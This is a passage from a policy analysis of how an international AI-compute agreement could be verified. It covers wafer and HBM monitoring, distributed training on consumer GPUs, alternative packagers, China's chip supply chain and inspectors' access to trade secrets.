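A cap on AI chips would leave production lines for phone chips running, and a country that left the agreement could switch them to accelerators. Chiam and colleagues estimate that 5 per cent of the 437,000 N3 wafers planned for phones in 2026 could make about 100,000 more Rubin GPUs. By their figures, all of those wafers could make about 2.8 million. The draft's production cap is meant to prevent this kind of spare capacity, but it can't do so at the wafer stage unless it also limits phone chips.

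Other governments would have about half a year's warning, though, because new wafers take that long to become finished accelerators. The 2.8 million Rubins would also need more than 22 million HBM stacks and enough packaging capacity. Limits on HBM and packaging would therefore delay a country that broke the agreement more than limits on wafers would. Inspectors would still have to watch ordinary memory factories, because their owners could convert DRAM lines to HBM, but stacking the memory takes extra equipment that inspectors could count.

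This is also a reason to monitor all advanced wafers, including those that customers say are for phones, so that nobody can hide an accelerator order among them.

### Pooling gaming cards and phones

Monitoring accelerator production would matter less if people could train advanced models on consumer devices spread across many homes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls distributed training the strongest sceptical argument in the literature. It cites reports that startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents, and that new methods need only a hundredth of the usual connection speed. If these methods keep improving, it warns, governments could within a decade lose the ability to detect large training runs.

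*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) presents this as an advantage, arguing that networks of smaller organisations could train capable models if developers could divide the work into parts that suit consumer hardware. It is still very uncertain whether developers can do this, because fitting a model onto the devices and synchronising them are difficult.

The low-communication methods do address one serious obstacle, the slow connections between devices. In the earlier 8-billion-parameter example, each device had to send 32 GB at every training step, which would take about 43 minutes on a home connection that uploads 100 megabits per second. Sending a hundredth of the data would take about 26 seconds. Memory remains a problem, since each 128 GB copy of the model still needs at least four RTX 5090s.

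*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) says that policymakers still need a precise estimate of the computing power available from pooled consumer graphics cards. A rough calculation shows how much depends on the size of the training run. The MIRI draft would ban runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. An RTX 5090 does 209.5 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. If it spent 30 per cent of that speed on useful work, which is optimistic over home internet connections, the run would take

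10²⁴ ÷ (0.3 × 209.5 trillion) ≈ 16 billion seconds,

or about 500 years on one card. Two thousand cards could finish it in three months.

By the same arithmetic, about 18,000 iPhones with the A20 Pro could do it by running eight hours a night. Phones are a much less realistic choice, though, because Apple built the Neural Engine to run models, not to train them, and even the 8-billion-parameter model would need the memory of at least 11 phones for each copy.

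Two thousand gaming cards are easy to hide if they are spread across many homes, so this objection is serious for a limit as low as 10²⁴ operations. It is weaker for higher limits. Two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would ban only training runs above 10²⁷ operations. A run of that size would take 2 million cards three months, and an organiser could hardly recruit that many owners in secret.

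As training methods improve, fewer cards will be needed to train a model of a given ability. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation required falls threefold each year, while Barnett cites estimates of up to sixtyfold. At the threefold rate, a model that needs 2 million cards today would need about 74,000 in three years. At the higher rates, monitoring factories would stop being enough much sooner.

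Tracking every gaming card would be a poor response. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and say it would be wrong to try. They would instead restrict research on distributed training and make reasonable efforts to monitor chip sales above one H100-equivalent. But three RTX 5090s exceed that threshold when measured by total processing performance (TPP). Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though he notes that a skilled group might hide such traffic. None of these measures is as reliable as monitoring a few large factories. The best argument for monitoring production is that it covers the fastest chips and could slow the largest projects for some years, even if it can't permanently stop all dangerous training.

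### More packagers, a Chinese supply chain and other substitutes

Packaging is spreading from TSMC to ASE, Amkor and Intel, so a rule that covered only TSMC's CoWoS would soon miss many accelerators. A rule could instead cover every package that contains HBM, whichever company assembles it. The memory makers' delivery records would reveal any new packager. The rule would still miss chips without HBM, such as Qualcomm's Dragonfly AI200. To cover those, inspectors would need to see the foundry's records of the die and check the finished product.

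China is harder to deal with because it is developing its own production of both processors and HBM. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judges that a country would find it very difficult to build a chip supply chain in secret. SMIC and CXMT are already publicly known, so the difficulty is getting inspectors into their factories. The MIRI draft assumes that China joins as a founding member and accepts inspections in return for inspections elsewhere. Without such an agreement, monitoring in Taiwan and South Korea would reveal little about Huawei's Ascend chips. For now, SMIC's lack of EUV machines and CXMT's low HBM yields limit the number of chips that this monitoring would miss.

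Restrictions may also give companies a reason to develop replacements faster, as export controls did with CXMT's HBM. Scarcity can have the same effect. Chiam and colleagues think the N3 shortage could push customers towards Intel and Samsung, and report that Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium are adopting Intel's packaging to different degrees. These examples don't show how much of the change a government limit would cause, since companies would look for second suppliers anyway. But they suggest that a limit works best while substitutes are scarce, and that regulators would have to keep widening it as new substitutes appeared.

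Monitoring alone creates much less of this pressure because it doesn't take chips away from anyone. A company might still avoid a monitored factory to protect its secrets, but it would have to accept a worse process or wait years for a new one.

### Protecting trade secrets

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak chip companies' sensitive information. The risk is particularly high if Chinese officials inspect TSMC, because details of its manufacturing process could help SMIC. Customers such as Apple and NVIDIA would also want to keep unreleased designs secret.

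Outsiders can already get some of this information. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that foundries see much of a chip's design and that independent teardowns can reveal its performance. But a teardown happens after the chip goes on sale, while an inspector could see the chip a year earlier. Teardowns also don't reveal how many wafers a customer ordered or how many dies failed.

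Inspectors don't need all of this to count accelerators. They could check a sample of wafers against a few figures from the foundry, as described earlier. They could also count packages at the exit without entering the production lines. A 1987 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union offers a partial model. Scher and colleagues write that inspectors under the treaty could weigh vehicles leaving former missile factories, and x-ray some of them, without entering the factories.

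Chips are harder to check from outside than missiles, because a small box can hold many of them and their purpose isn't obvious from their appearance, so inspectors would need to open some boxes and test some chips. At the packaging plant, they could do this without seeing the most valuable secrets of the wafer process, and they could check the foundry's count against the number of HBM stacks.
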